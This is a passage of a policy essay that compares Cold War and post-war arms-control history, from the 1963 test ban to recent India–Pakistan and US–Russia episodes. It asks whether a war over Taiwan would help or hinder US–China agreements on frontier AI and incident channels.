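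Kennedy still needed the Senate to approve the treaty, and for that he needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, not to testify against it. They agreed once he accepted their conditions, which included continued underground testing and better American equipment for detecting foreign tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis.

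### What existed before October 1962

Neither agreement was a new idea.

| Proposal | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Ideas and drafts existed from 1954. | The two governments signed in June 1963. |
| Ban on all tests | Formal talks began in 1958 and came close in spring 1960. The Soviets refused all inspections from late 1961. | The Soviets accepted two or three inspections in December 1962 and withdrew the offer in July 1963. |
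| Ban on all but underground tests | Washington raised it in 1959, 1961 and 1962, with a full draft in August 1962. The Soviets refused each time. | The Soviets went on refusing until late spring 1963, then accepted in July. |

The pressure for a test ban came from fallout. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. Scientists then found radiation in food. In May 1955, according to Salem Press' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union proposed an international agreement to stop testing. American health agencies tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

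Fallout was a shared hazard, a danger that both sides attributed to the technology rather than to each other's intent. Soviet and American mothers had equal reason to worry about strontium in milk, whichever country had set off the bomb. Concern about fallout began eight years before the missile crisis and would have continued without it.

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and worked out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US cooperation with rivals, notes that this informal moratorium lasted nearly three years, through a change of president. But new American data soon suggested that underground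 tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and Washington asked for more inspections. The data was wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

Even so, by the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would halt temporarily. The leaders were due to settle the length of that halt and the number of inspections in Paris in May, at the summit that collapsed over the American spy plane.

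The moratorium ended in the summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a second crisis, over the status of Berlin. Goodby, who worked on arms control in Kennedy's government, recalls that the new series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at more than fifty megatons. The United States then resumed testing too, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. One American series in the Pacific ran from April to 3 November 1962, continuing throughout the missile crisis.

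The test ban talks therefore went through three US–Soviet crises in two and a half years. The spy plane crisis broke up a near-agreement, the Berlin crisis accompanied the end of a working moratorium, and the Cuban crisis came nine months before a treaty. The negotiators, proposals and technical problems were much the same each time, which makes this a better comparison than most. It is evidence against the idea that a crisis by itself makes rivals more willing to agree. Cuba was probably different because both leaders had been frightened and the confrontation had ended. The spy plane dispute was still unresolved when the Paris summit failed, as was the Berlin dispute when Khrushchev resumed testing.

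On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis began, Kennedy and Macmillan announced that they were willing to negotiate the limited test ban. In September, American and Soviet scientists met at a conference of the Pugwash movement, which brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War, and endorsed using automatic seismic stations to monitor a ban. At the end of that month, Kennedy's advisers were trying to make sense of a secret letter from Khrushchev. The transcript *Meeting on the Soviet Union* shows that the Soviets thought Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that Washington would accept a long moratorium on testing.

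### How much the crisis caused

There is a strong case that the crisis led to the hotline. According to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, the crisis gave the final impetus to an idea that had been around since 1954. The two governments had not acted on the idea before the crisis, but they signed an agreement less than eight months after it ended. The crisis had shown that messages between them travelled too slowly, and the hotline fixed that specific problem. It was also cheap and gave away no secrets. The governments might eventually have built one without the crisis, but it is hard to think of another reason for them to agree to it in the first half of 1963.

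It is less clear that the crisis helped bring about the test ban. The best evidence that it did is that Khrushchev accepted inspections in December 1962 after refusing them for a year. Burr and Montford also judge that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a treaty. But Khrushchev's concession did not produce an agreement, and for half a year after the crisis he rejected the limited ban, which required no inspections. That delay is hard to explain if fear was driving him. He may have wanted a complete ban and settled for the limited one when he couldn't get it. In that case the crisis made him want an agreement, but other factors determined which one he got and when.

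Fear of nuclear war did not guarantee agreement on inspections. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and suggests that beliefs like this led states to accept international inspections under the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Finke then assumes that governments negotiating a limit on AI would take its dangers about as seriously. The winter of 1962–63 is a discouraging precedent, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had just been through such a crisis and still could not resolve a difference of four inspections a year. The 1968 treaty avoided this problem partly by letting the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so the inspections applied mainly to other states.

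The crisis may also have helped through domestic politics. Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013), a newspaper column, credits the treaty to the standing Kennedy gained from the crisis. A president who had made the Soviets take their missiles home was hard to accuse of weakness. This is plausible for Kennedy, but it can't explain why Khrushchev agreed to the treaty, since he had lost standing and had more reason to look for a success.

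One rival explanation is the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. China was about to build its own bomb, and Kennedy and his advisers hoped a treaty would press it to stop, or at least isolate it. While Kennedy's envoy, Harriman, was in Moscow, Deng Xiaoping was there too, attacking Soviet policy in separate talks. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to show up China as the country that refused to cooperate. The timing fits well, because the quarrel was worsening in the same weeks that Khrushchev changed his mind. But Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and he argued that having the bomb would make Beijing "more restrained", which fits this explanation less well. Wang (2020) also disputes the common view that Kennedy pursued the treaty to split the two communist powers.

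China had decided in the mid-1950s to develop nuclear weapons, soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. If that crisis influenced Mao, it pushed him towards arming.

Washington and Beijing now have no obvious equivalent of China in 1963, because no third country is close enough behind them in AI to give them a strong shared reason to hold it back. Both do have reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which might have a similar but smaller effect.

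Another explanation is that the test ban was part of a political settlement over Germany, and that the missile crisis was not the main reason for it. West Germany had renounced the development of nuclear weapons on its own soil in 1954. But *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) recounts that in the early 1960s NATO was discussing a jointly crewed nuclear fleet, which would have given West Germany a limited say over Western weapons. The plan alarmed Moscow. Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* argues that the question of a nuclear-armed Germany was central to the Cold War, and that a fairly stable peace became possible only when the powers had resolved it. His chapter *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010) describes the bargain Kennedy wanted, in which the United States would keep West Germany non-nuclear and respect the Soviet position in Eastern Europe, and the Soviets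 would leave West Berlin alone.

Some evidence doesn't fit this view well. In Moscow, Harriman played down the spread of nuclear weapons because Khrushchev and his foreign minister showed no interest in it. The Americans and Soviets were also still bargaining over nuclear sharing in NATO between 1964 and 1966, so the treaty can't have settled the matter. Jervis raises a more general doubt in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), which discusses a later book by Trachtenberg. He thinks Trachtenberg makes leaders look too consistent, when they often improvise under pressure.

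Trachtenberg's account of 1961 suggests that a crisis can delay an agreement when only one side is afraid. When Kennedy first signalled the bargain, the Soviets concluded that he was making concessions because he feared a war over Berlin, so they saw a reason to prolong the crisis and find out what else he would concede. If a fight over Taiwan frightened Washington much more than Beijing, or the reverse, the calmer government might likewise demand more.

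The simplest explanation for the treaty, that it needed no inspectors, accounts well for its form but not for its date. Atmospheric tests release debris and sound waves that other countries can detect from outside the tester's borders, so by leaving out underground tests the negotiators removed the subject that had stalled them since 1958. But that limited ban had been available since 1959. The *Crimson* reported in March 1963 that improved seismology had made the American insistence on inspection visits look unwarranted even for underground tests, yet no complete ban followed.

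The crisis probably made the test ban happen sooner, though nobody can say with much confidence by how many years. Without it there would still have been a draft treaty, a worldwide campaign against fallout and a Soviet leader at odds with China, so a treaty by the mid-1960s seems more likely than not.

### What the agreements left alone

Khrushchev had wanted more than a test ban. On 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty, he said that it "does not mean an end of the arms race" and called for a non-aggression pact between the two blocs, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War*. His foreign minister had pressed for the pact throughout the Moscow talks. The Western envoys voiced support for the pact but did not pursue it, and kept the talks to the test ban.

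Mastny (2008), in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, asks whether 1963 was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tensions. Arguably it was, because both leaders were unusually willing to deal, and Kennedy set aside Khrushchev's request for a wider political agreement. Kennedy had reasons to do so, as West Germany feared that a non-aggression formula together with the test ban would raise East Germany's standing and erode hopes of reunification, according to Time's *Cold War*. He would have had to push the pact through against an ally, and he might have lost the treaty. But if the months after a crisis are unusually good for agreements, a narrow agreement may use up the opportunity for a wider one, and Kennedy and Khrushchev did not get another.

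The arms race continued after the 1963 treaty. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, underground testing continued for three more decades, and negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996. That ban has still not entered into force. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit the size of underground tests, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. France and China never signed the 1963 treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests up to 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific.

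An essay in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies". Weapons designers learned to do almost everything underground they had once done in the open, and they perfected missile defences and missiles with several warheads. The number of weapons had begun to grow before the crisis, and the treaty did nothing to slow that growth. According to *Cold War*, a set of study notes from RemNote, the United States increased its intercontinental missiles from 63 in 1961 to 424 in 1964. It had about 32,000 nuclear warheads by the middle of the decade, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020).

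The treaty ended American, British and Soviet nuclear testing in the atmosphere, which benefited public health. It reduced radioactive fallout, a hazard shared by the American and Soviet populations, but barely limited the competition between their militaries. A similar AI agreement might cover accidents that spread across borders while the United States and China kept training stronger models as fast as they could.

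### Which conditions would survive a Taiwan war

Five circumstances made the agreements of 1963 easier to reach, and a war over Taiwan would not affect them all equally.

- There were almost no combat deaths. Kennedy had one dead pilot to answer for, and he chose not to retaliate. Any war between American and Chinese forces would remove this condition, and even a short naval battle could kill hundreds or thousands of people.

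- Both leaders stayed in office long enough to act on what they had been through. They had about a year. An assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963, and Khrushchev fell the following October. A long war over Taiwan could easily outlast an American president, and defeat might bring down a Chinese leader. The successors would inherit the losses without necessarily sharing the fear, although new leaders sometimes find it easier to deal with an old enemy.

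- The settlement let each leader claim something. Kennedy could point to the missiles leaving Cuba, and Khrushchev to the American promise not to invade. The Jupiters were a concession that one side could make in secret because few people cared about them. Nobody could hide who governed Taiwan at the end of a war. A quarantine would be easier to settle this way, since Beijing could announce that its customs operation had achieved its purpose and send the ships home.

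- Negotiators had drafts ready. This condition could survive a war, provided that officials had done the work beforehand. AI drafts would go out of date faster, though. The test ban text was eleven months old when the Moscow talks began, and the physics of a nuclear explosion had not changed in the meantime. A definition of a dangerous AI model written eleven months before a war might describe systems that nobody used any more.

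- Each side could check the limits from a distance. For limits on frontier models this condition is already missing, so a war would have nothing to remove. Baker points out that remote sensors do most of the work in verifying test bans, whereas rules on AI training would presumably require inspections to confirm that the monitoring devices on the chips were present and intact. In 1963 the negotiators could drop underground tests and still have a treaty worth signing. With AI, the activity that is hard to see from outside is the training itself, and a treaty that left it out would not limit frontier models at all. An incident channel has no such problem, because each side finds out whether it works by using it.

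## What followed when rivals fought

When Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated in 1963, their confrontation had killed almost no one, so countries that have fought each other are a better guide to the aftermath of a war over Taiwan. The table compares five wars or border clashes, one armed standoff, and the war in Ukraine, where the United States has armed Ukraine but not joined the fighting.

A risk-reduction agreement here means one that makes another clash or an accident less likely and goes beyond the terms that stopped the shooting. It can limit forces, or it can be what Fujimoto and Benz call a confidence-building measure, which lowers risk through openness and cooperation. "Normal relations" means that each country has an ambassador in the other's capital. Years are counted from the end of the fighting or standoff. Most of the casualty figures are disputed.

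| Case | Soldiers killed | How it ended | Territory settled? | First risk-reduction agreement | Normal relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, Korea, 1950–53 | About 36,600 American; 200,000 Chinese by China's count | Armistice after a long stalemate | No | 44 years (1998) | 25 years (1979) |
| India and China, 1962 | About 1,400 Indian, and 1,700 missing; 700 Chinese | China won, then pulled back | No | 31 years (1993) | 14 years (1976) |
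| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | About 60 Soviet; Chinese deaths uncertain | Talks, under a Soviet nuclear threat | Between 1991 and 2004 | 1 month (spoken, 1969) | 1 year (1970) |
| Egypt and Israel, 1973 | About 2,600 Israeli on all fronts; 5,000–15,000 Egyptian | Ceasefire under American and Soviet pressure | Almost all by 1982 | 3 months (1974) | 6 years (1980) |
| India and Pakistan, standoff of 2001–02 | About 800 Indian, mostly from mines and accidents | Both armies stood down | No | 1 year (2003) | Under 1 year (2003) |
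| US and Russia, Ukraine, since 2022 | Officially none between the two | The war continues | No | None, and New START lapsed in 2026 | Never broken off |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | About 20 by the two governments' own counts | Ceasefire after four days | No | None by late 2026 | Not by late 2026 |

### The United States and China after Korea

The Korean War is the only war the United States and the People's Republic of China have fought against each other. The truce talks took two years, mostly because the two sides could not agree on whether prisoners should be sent home against their will. Nearly half of American casualties came after the talks began.

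The Korean armistice of July 1953 did provide for inspections. It barred both sides from bringing in new kinds of weapons, and teams from four neutral countries (Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia) were supposed to watch five ports in the north and five in the south. The American-led command soon complained that the two communist members obstructed inspections in the north and spied in the south. It stopped the teams' work in the south in 1956, about three years after the armistice, and renounced the ban on new weapons in 1957. American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in January 1958.

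The Korean War also created much of today's dispute over Taiwan. In January 1950 Harry Truman said the United States would give no military aid to the Nationalists on the island, and many American officials expected it to fall. Two days after North Korea invaded the South that June, Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. By the end of 1954 the United States had signed a defence treaty with the Nationalists.

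American and Chinese ambassadors started meeting in Geneva in August 1955 and met 136 times over the next fifteen years. Their only agreement, reached in the first six weeks, was to let each other's civilians go home. The Americans then asked China to renounce the use of force, including over Taiwan, and China replied that Taiwan was an internal matter. In 1954–55 and again in 1958, the two countries came close to fighting over islands held by the Nationalists.

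Relations improved only when both governments were worried about the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, and the two sides declared that they wished to reduce the danger of military conflict. If we count that declaration as a risk-reduction agreement, the wait was 19 years instead of 44.

These figures probably overstate how long a freeze would last after a war over Taiwan. In 1950 the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, and the two countries had no hotline to restore and little trade to lose. They now have embassies, extensive trade and a list of agreements that officials could revive. On the other hand, the Korean War was about a third country, while a war over Taiwan would be about the subject that blocked the talks in Geneva.

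### India and China after 1962

China attacked Indian positions in the Himalayas on 20 October 1962, two days before Kennedy told Americans about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. China declared a ceasefire a month later, around the time Kennedy lifted the naval blockade of Cuba. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline within eight months, while India and China took 31 years to reach their first agreement on keeping the border quiet.

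Humiliation is a more likely reason for such a long delay than the number of deaths, since the war killed far fewer people than Korea. The Indian army collapsed, and during the war the Indian parliament resolved to drive the Chinese from Indian soil, however long it took. No later Indian government could easily sign something that looked like giving up. China had also removed the most urgent reason for a deal by pulling its troops back 20 kilometres, which ended daily contact between the two armies.

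Relations between India and China improved more after a standoff in which hardly anyone was hurt than after their 1962 war. In 1986–87 both countries moved large forces towards a disputed valley called Sumdorong Chu and then stood down. Rajiv Gandhi went to Beijing in December 1988, the first visit by an Indian prime minister for 34 years, and in 1993 the two governments agreed to respect the existing line of control. The end of the Cold War also helped, because India was losing its Soviet backer.

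A second agreement, in 1996, barred both armies from opening fire within two kilometres of the line. When soldiers clashed in the Galwan valley in June 2020, they fought with clubs and stones. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died. The fighting might well have been worse without the rule, but the two governments took until October 2024 to agree on how to patrol the rest of the line.

### The United States and Russia since 2022

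The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023, a year after he invaded Ukraine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before Russia returned to the treaty, and he wanted Britain and France included in any future arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response.

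Russia still largely kept to the treaty's limits. American officials found no large-scale breach after the suspension, although they thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The war therefore ended verification well before Russia stopped restraining its arsenal. Losing verification would do more damage to an AI agreement, because AI training is much harder than missiles to monitor from outside.

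In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized" one (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, there was still no dialogue because Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks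 Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

On the day the treaty expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore the high-level military talks that Washington had halted just before the invasion, according to Reuters' *US, Russia to reestablish military-to-military talks* (2026). They lost the top rung of the ladder of agreements and regained something close to the bottom one while the war was still going on.

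In October 2022 American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and Joe Biden compared the danger to the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by phone twice in three days, and the heads of the CIA and Russia's foreign intelligence service met in Turkey in November. Three months later, Putin suspended New START. The suspension counts against the idea that a crisis makes rivals more likely to reach agreements, unless the fear was mostly on the American side. In that case, Putin had good reason to keep using the threat.

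Even without the war in Ukraine, a replacement for New START was far from certain. The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin used in 2021, so the two countries would have needed a new treaty by 2026 anyway. Washington had also pulled out of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, before the invasion.

But the war did change how Moscow thinks about arms control. During the Cold War, the superpowers usually tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. One exception was a 1979 arms treaty, which the US Senate never approved because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, now rejects that separation. Two days before New START expired, he said that even a dialogue on nuclear stability would need "far-reaching shifts" in how the United States treats Russia overall. If Beijing took the same view after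 a war over Taiwan, AI talks would have to wait until relations improved more generally.

In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration doesn't mention Ukraine or Taiwan, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, and the line about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Leaders can evidently make a statement of principle in the middle of a war, but doing so requires them to give up very little.

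### Egypt and Israel after 1973

Among real wars, the war of October 1973 best supports the thesis that fighting makes later agreements between rivals more likely. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and more than 7,000 Egyptian and Israeli soldiers died in under three weeks. Within days of the ceasefire, Egyptian and Israeli generals were talking in a tent on the Cairo–Suez road. In January 1974 the two governments agreed to separate their forces.

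That agreement set limits that outsiders could check. Egypt could keep 7,000 men and 30 tanks on the strip of Sinai it had recaptured, with United Nations troops in a buffer zone and American aircraft photographing both sides. A second agreement in 1975 added early-warning stations in the Sinai passes, some staffed by American civilians. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, flew to Jerusalem in 1977, and the peace treaty followed in 1979. So verified limits can come soon after a war, but in this case verification depended on a third party that both sides needed and more or less trusted.

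The same two countries had fought in 1967 with the opposite result. Israel took Sinai in six days, and the Arab states declared that September that they would not make peace with Israel, recognize it or negotiate with it. Egypt and Israel were soon shelling each other across the Suez Canal. The usual explanation for the difference is that Egypt's army did well enough in the first days of the 1973 war for Sadat to make concessions without looking beaten, while Israel learned that it could not hold the canal without heavy losses. Zartman would call this a hurting stalemate.

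Sadat had made a similar offer before the war. In February 1971 he proposed that Israel pull back partway so that Egypt could reopen the canal, but the two sides couldn't agree on terms. The war seems to have made an existing idea acceptable, much as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline.

Syria fought in the same war but never made peace with Israel. The two countries signed a disengagement agreement in May 1974, and the front stayed mostly quiet for about fifty years. Israel kept the Golan Heights, however, whereas it returned Sinai to Egypt. Syria and Israel therefore reduced the risk of fighting without a territorial settlement, but achieved little else. Similarly limited risk reduction is probably the more realistic hope after a war over Taiwan, because the United States and China could not resolve their dispute by returning territory as Israel and Egypt did.

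Sadat also stood to gain a patron, because he was moving Egypt from the Soviet side to the American one. Washington gave Egypt and Israel billions of dollars in aid, and no outside power is in a position to do the same for the United States and China.

### The refused phone call of 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao (Damansky), a disputed river island, and a larger battle followed on 15 March. On 21 March the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to call the Chinese leaders on the direct telephone line between the capitals. The Chinese operator refused to put him through and called him a revisionist. Beijing then told Moscow to use diplomatic channels because the telephone was unsuitable given the state of relations.

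The clashes continued until August. That month, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. On 11 September, after a trip to Hanoi for Ho Chi Minh's funeral, Kosygin met the Chinese prime minister, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport for several hours. They agreed orally that their troops should avoid clashes and leave the border as it was. Formal talks opened in October, and ambassadors returned the next year.

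A refused call did not prevent talks six months later, so a war that cuts the AI incident channel need not end all communication for good. But in the earlier conflict, the channel failed when it would have been most useful, between the second battle and the nuclear threats.

The agreement was also very limited. Soviet and Chinese negotiators argued for years about whether there were any disputed areas. The Soviet Union kept adding troops along the border, and the two countries signed no written agreement on military restraint there until 1990, after Gorbachev had visited Beijing and restored normal relations between the two communist parties. Fear of a nuclear strike got the two sides talking within months, but they remained rivals for twenty years.

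Cohen uses the 1969 clashes to support his theory about fear, so they cannot double as an independent test of it.

### India and Pakistan, before and after May 2025

In February 1999 the leaders of India and Pakistan met in Lahore, and their officials signed a memorandum that promised advance notice of ballistic missile tests and immediate notice of nuclear accidents. Fighting broke out at Kargil three months later. The two countries did not sign the agreement on missile tests until October 2005, or the one on nuclear accidents until February 2007.

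It seems to me that the fighting in 1999 delayed two nearly finished agreements by six to eight years, and that the fright of the 2001–02 standoff only helped to undo the damage. Both governments might have been slow to turn the Lahore promises into treaties anyway. Supporters of the thesis can point out that both agreements followed the standoff, as did the November 2003 ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir. If we start counting in 2002, the crisis does seem to have opened a window for agreement, but that leaves out the earlier delay.

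The terms India and Pakistan agreed are a useful model for an agreement on reporting AI incidents. Each country gives the other at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile, and immediate notice of any nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout or start a war. Neither has to admit inspectors. Days before the agreement on accidents was signed, bombs on a train from Delhi towards Lahore killed 68 people, most of them Pakistanis, but the foreign ministers still went ahead with their meeting.

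Some of the cooperation in those years was secret. After two attempts on President Musharraf's life, Indian intelligence helped foil a third, the analyst Tara Kartha writes in Global Southasia's *Beneath the rhetoric, India and Pakistan find room for cooperation* (2026). American pressure on Pakistan may also explain part of the improvement.

The most recent combat between nuclear-armed rivals, India and Pakistan, began on 7 May 2025. Two weeks earlier, gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck targets there with missiles. Both sides used drones, missiles and aircraft for four days. They stopped on 10 May, after American pressure and a call between the two officers who direct military operations. Those officers' staffs have spoken every week for years, so the phone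 line between them, unlike the one in 1969, was in regular use when the fighting began.

No new risk-reduction agreement has followed. The nearest thing was an unofficial meeting in Colombo in June 2026 on crisis communication and preventing escalation. Serving officials from both foreign ministries attended, which Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, calls unusual. A retired diplomat told Yousaf that the Indian government was not yet ready to make a move. More than 100 prominent Indians and Pakistanis then appealed to the two prime ministers (Afzal, 2026, *India and Pakistan Need a New Strategic Dialogue*). Nirupama Rao, who once headed India's foreign service, writes in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that she thinks relations are colder than at almost any time since 1947.

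The two countries have also lost an agreement unrelated to weapons, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides their shared rivers and which they had kept through three wars. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Indus Treaty Frozen Till Terror Ends* (2026), India suspended it on 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack and two weeks before the missile strikes, and said in July 2026 that it would stay suspended until Pakistan stopped supporting cross-border terrorism. Global Rift's *India Froze the Indus Treaty. Now the Water Itself Is the Weapon* (2026) reports that diplomats from the two countries were still arguing about it at the United Nations Security Council in November 2026.

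India has gained little water so far from suspending the treaty, because it lacks the reservoirs to hold more (Hindustan Times, *17 months after abeyance*, 2026). Its government suspended this useful technical agreement mainly to punish Pakistan. An AI incident channel would be an equally convenient target, because a government could suspend it within hours.

The older nuclear agreements between India and Pakistan have done better. Every January since 1992, including in 2026, the two countries have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites they have promised not to attack. Routine exchanges that few voters notice may be easier to keep up than a treaty about water.

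Cohen's theory fits the aftermath of May 2025 reasonably well. Neither leader has said that he expected nuclear war, and both governments claimed victory. Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to nuclear blackmail, and Pakistan promoted its army chief to field marshal. If the theory is right, another confrontation is more likely than an agreement. But only a year and a half has passed, and India and Pakistan took three years to reach their agreement on missile tests after the 2001–02 standoff.

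### The United States and China short of war

Washington and Beijing have had several confrontations since 1979, but only the first clearly helped to produce an agreement. In 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university. China fired missiles into the sea near the island over the next nine months, and in March 1996 Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. In January 1998 the two governments signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea, their first military agreement of this kind.

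Hardly anyone had been hurt, so this case is fairly similar to Cuba. As with Cuba, part of the explanation for the agreement predates the crisis. An American carrier had a tense encounter with a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea in 1994, and American officers already wanted a way to discuss such incidents. China also responded to the crisis by buying and building weapons that could keep American carriers away. The agreement only committed the two sides to meet, and it contained no rules for ships and aircraft, unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

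In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said the bombing was a mistake, but many Chinese did not believe it. Beijing suspended military contacts and arms control talks for months.

A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American diplomats and officers spent the first hours phoning Chinese officials who did not answer. The two militaries held a special meeting that September under the 1998 agreement, but did not agree on rules for encounters between their ships until 2014 or between their aircraft until 2015. The collision had no visible effect on the rules for more than a decade, even though such rules could prevent accidents of this kind.

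When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including the annual meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation in five other areas, such as climate change and drugs. Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, 15 months after the visit, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. In summer 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear stability because of American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

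Beijing took more than a year to resume talks on avoiding collisions after the 2022 crisis, in which nobody died. Chinese leaders seem to treat such talks as something the United States has to earn, while American officials usually regard them as most necessary when relations are worst. A war would make this disagreement much sharper, because Beijing would be cutting off talks over deaths rather than a visit.

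### What separates the cases

Deaths alone do not explain which rivals reached agreements soon. At least twice as many soldiers died in the Egyptian–Israeli war as in the war between India and China, yet Egypt and Israel reached their first agreement in three months, while India and China took 31 years. Rivals also did not have to settle their territorial disputes first. The Soviet Union and China agreed to avoid clashes, and India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other of missile tests, while their borders were still in dispute.

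Physical contact between the armies fits the pattern better. In Sinai each army had troops behind the other's lines, in Kashmir the two sides were regularly firing artillery at each other, and Soviet and Chinese patrols were visiting the same islands, so all six governments had an immediate danger to remove. A buffer zone separated the armies in Korea after 1953, and China's withdrawal separated them in the Himalayas after 1962, so those governments could stay hostile with less immediate danger. The exception is May 2025, when the two armies in Kashmir remained as close as ever but no new agreement followed.

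If this explanation is right, a war over Taiwan would have mixed effects. The two navies could separate when it ended, which would make an agreement somewhat less urgent. But they would probably still meet around the island every week. An agreement on how armed drones and ships should behave there would therefore address a danger both sides could see, unlike a shared test for dangerous AI models.

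Outside pressure also helped in 1973 and 2002, when the United States had influence over both sides. In 2025 it had some influence over both, enough for a ceasefire but nothing more. No country has that kind of influence over both Washington and Beijing. The Soviet Union and China had no mediator in 1969, and fear of nuclear attack seems to have been enough for a spoken understanding. That understanding is the most relevant of the quick agreements for Taiwan, but also the weakest.

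All of this rests on seven cases, and with so few it is easy to find a pattern by accident. Suppose that we try ten yes-or-no explanations, none of which has any real effect, and that each is equally likely to be true or false in any given case. There are 128 possible patterns of seven answers. Sixteen of them match the outcomes, or their exact opposite, with at most one exception. The chance that at least one of the ten explanations does this well is therefore

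1 − (1 − 16/128)¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

The explanation about contact between armies matches six of the seven outcomes, which is no better than we should expect by chance after trying a few explanations.

The cases are not a random sample either. Historians write about 1969 and 1973 because something remarkable followed, and they write less about rivals who fought and stayed hostile. That probably makes quick agreements look more common than they are. China also fought in three of the cases and India in three, so a habit of either government could be mistaken for a general rule.

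## What statistical studies of rivalry, ceasefires and arms control find

Seven cases are too few to tell a pattern from luck, but political scientists have built much larger datasets, some going back to 1816 or earlier. The studies below examine when rivalries end, which ceasefires last and when states agree to limit their arms. None directly tests whether a war or crisis makes rivals more likely to sign an agreement.

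### Shocks and the end of rivalries

Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries between pairs of states since 1816. They class only 63 as enduring, which means at least six militarized disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) over at least 20 years. The other 95% or so fade before they reach that stage. The enduring rivalries include those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. The United States and China, which fought in Korea and have repeatedly confronted each other over Taiwan, are also enduring rivals.

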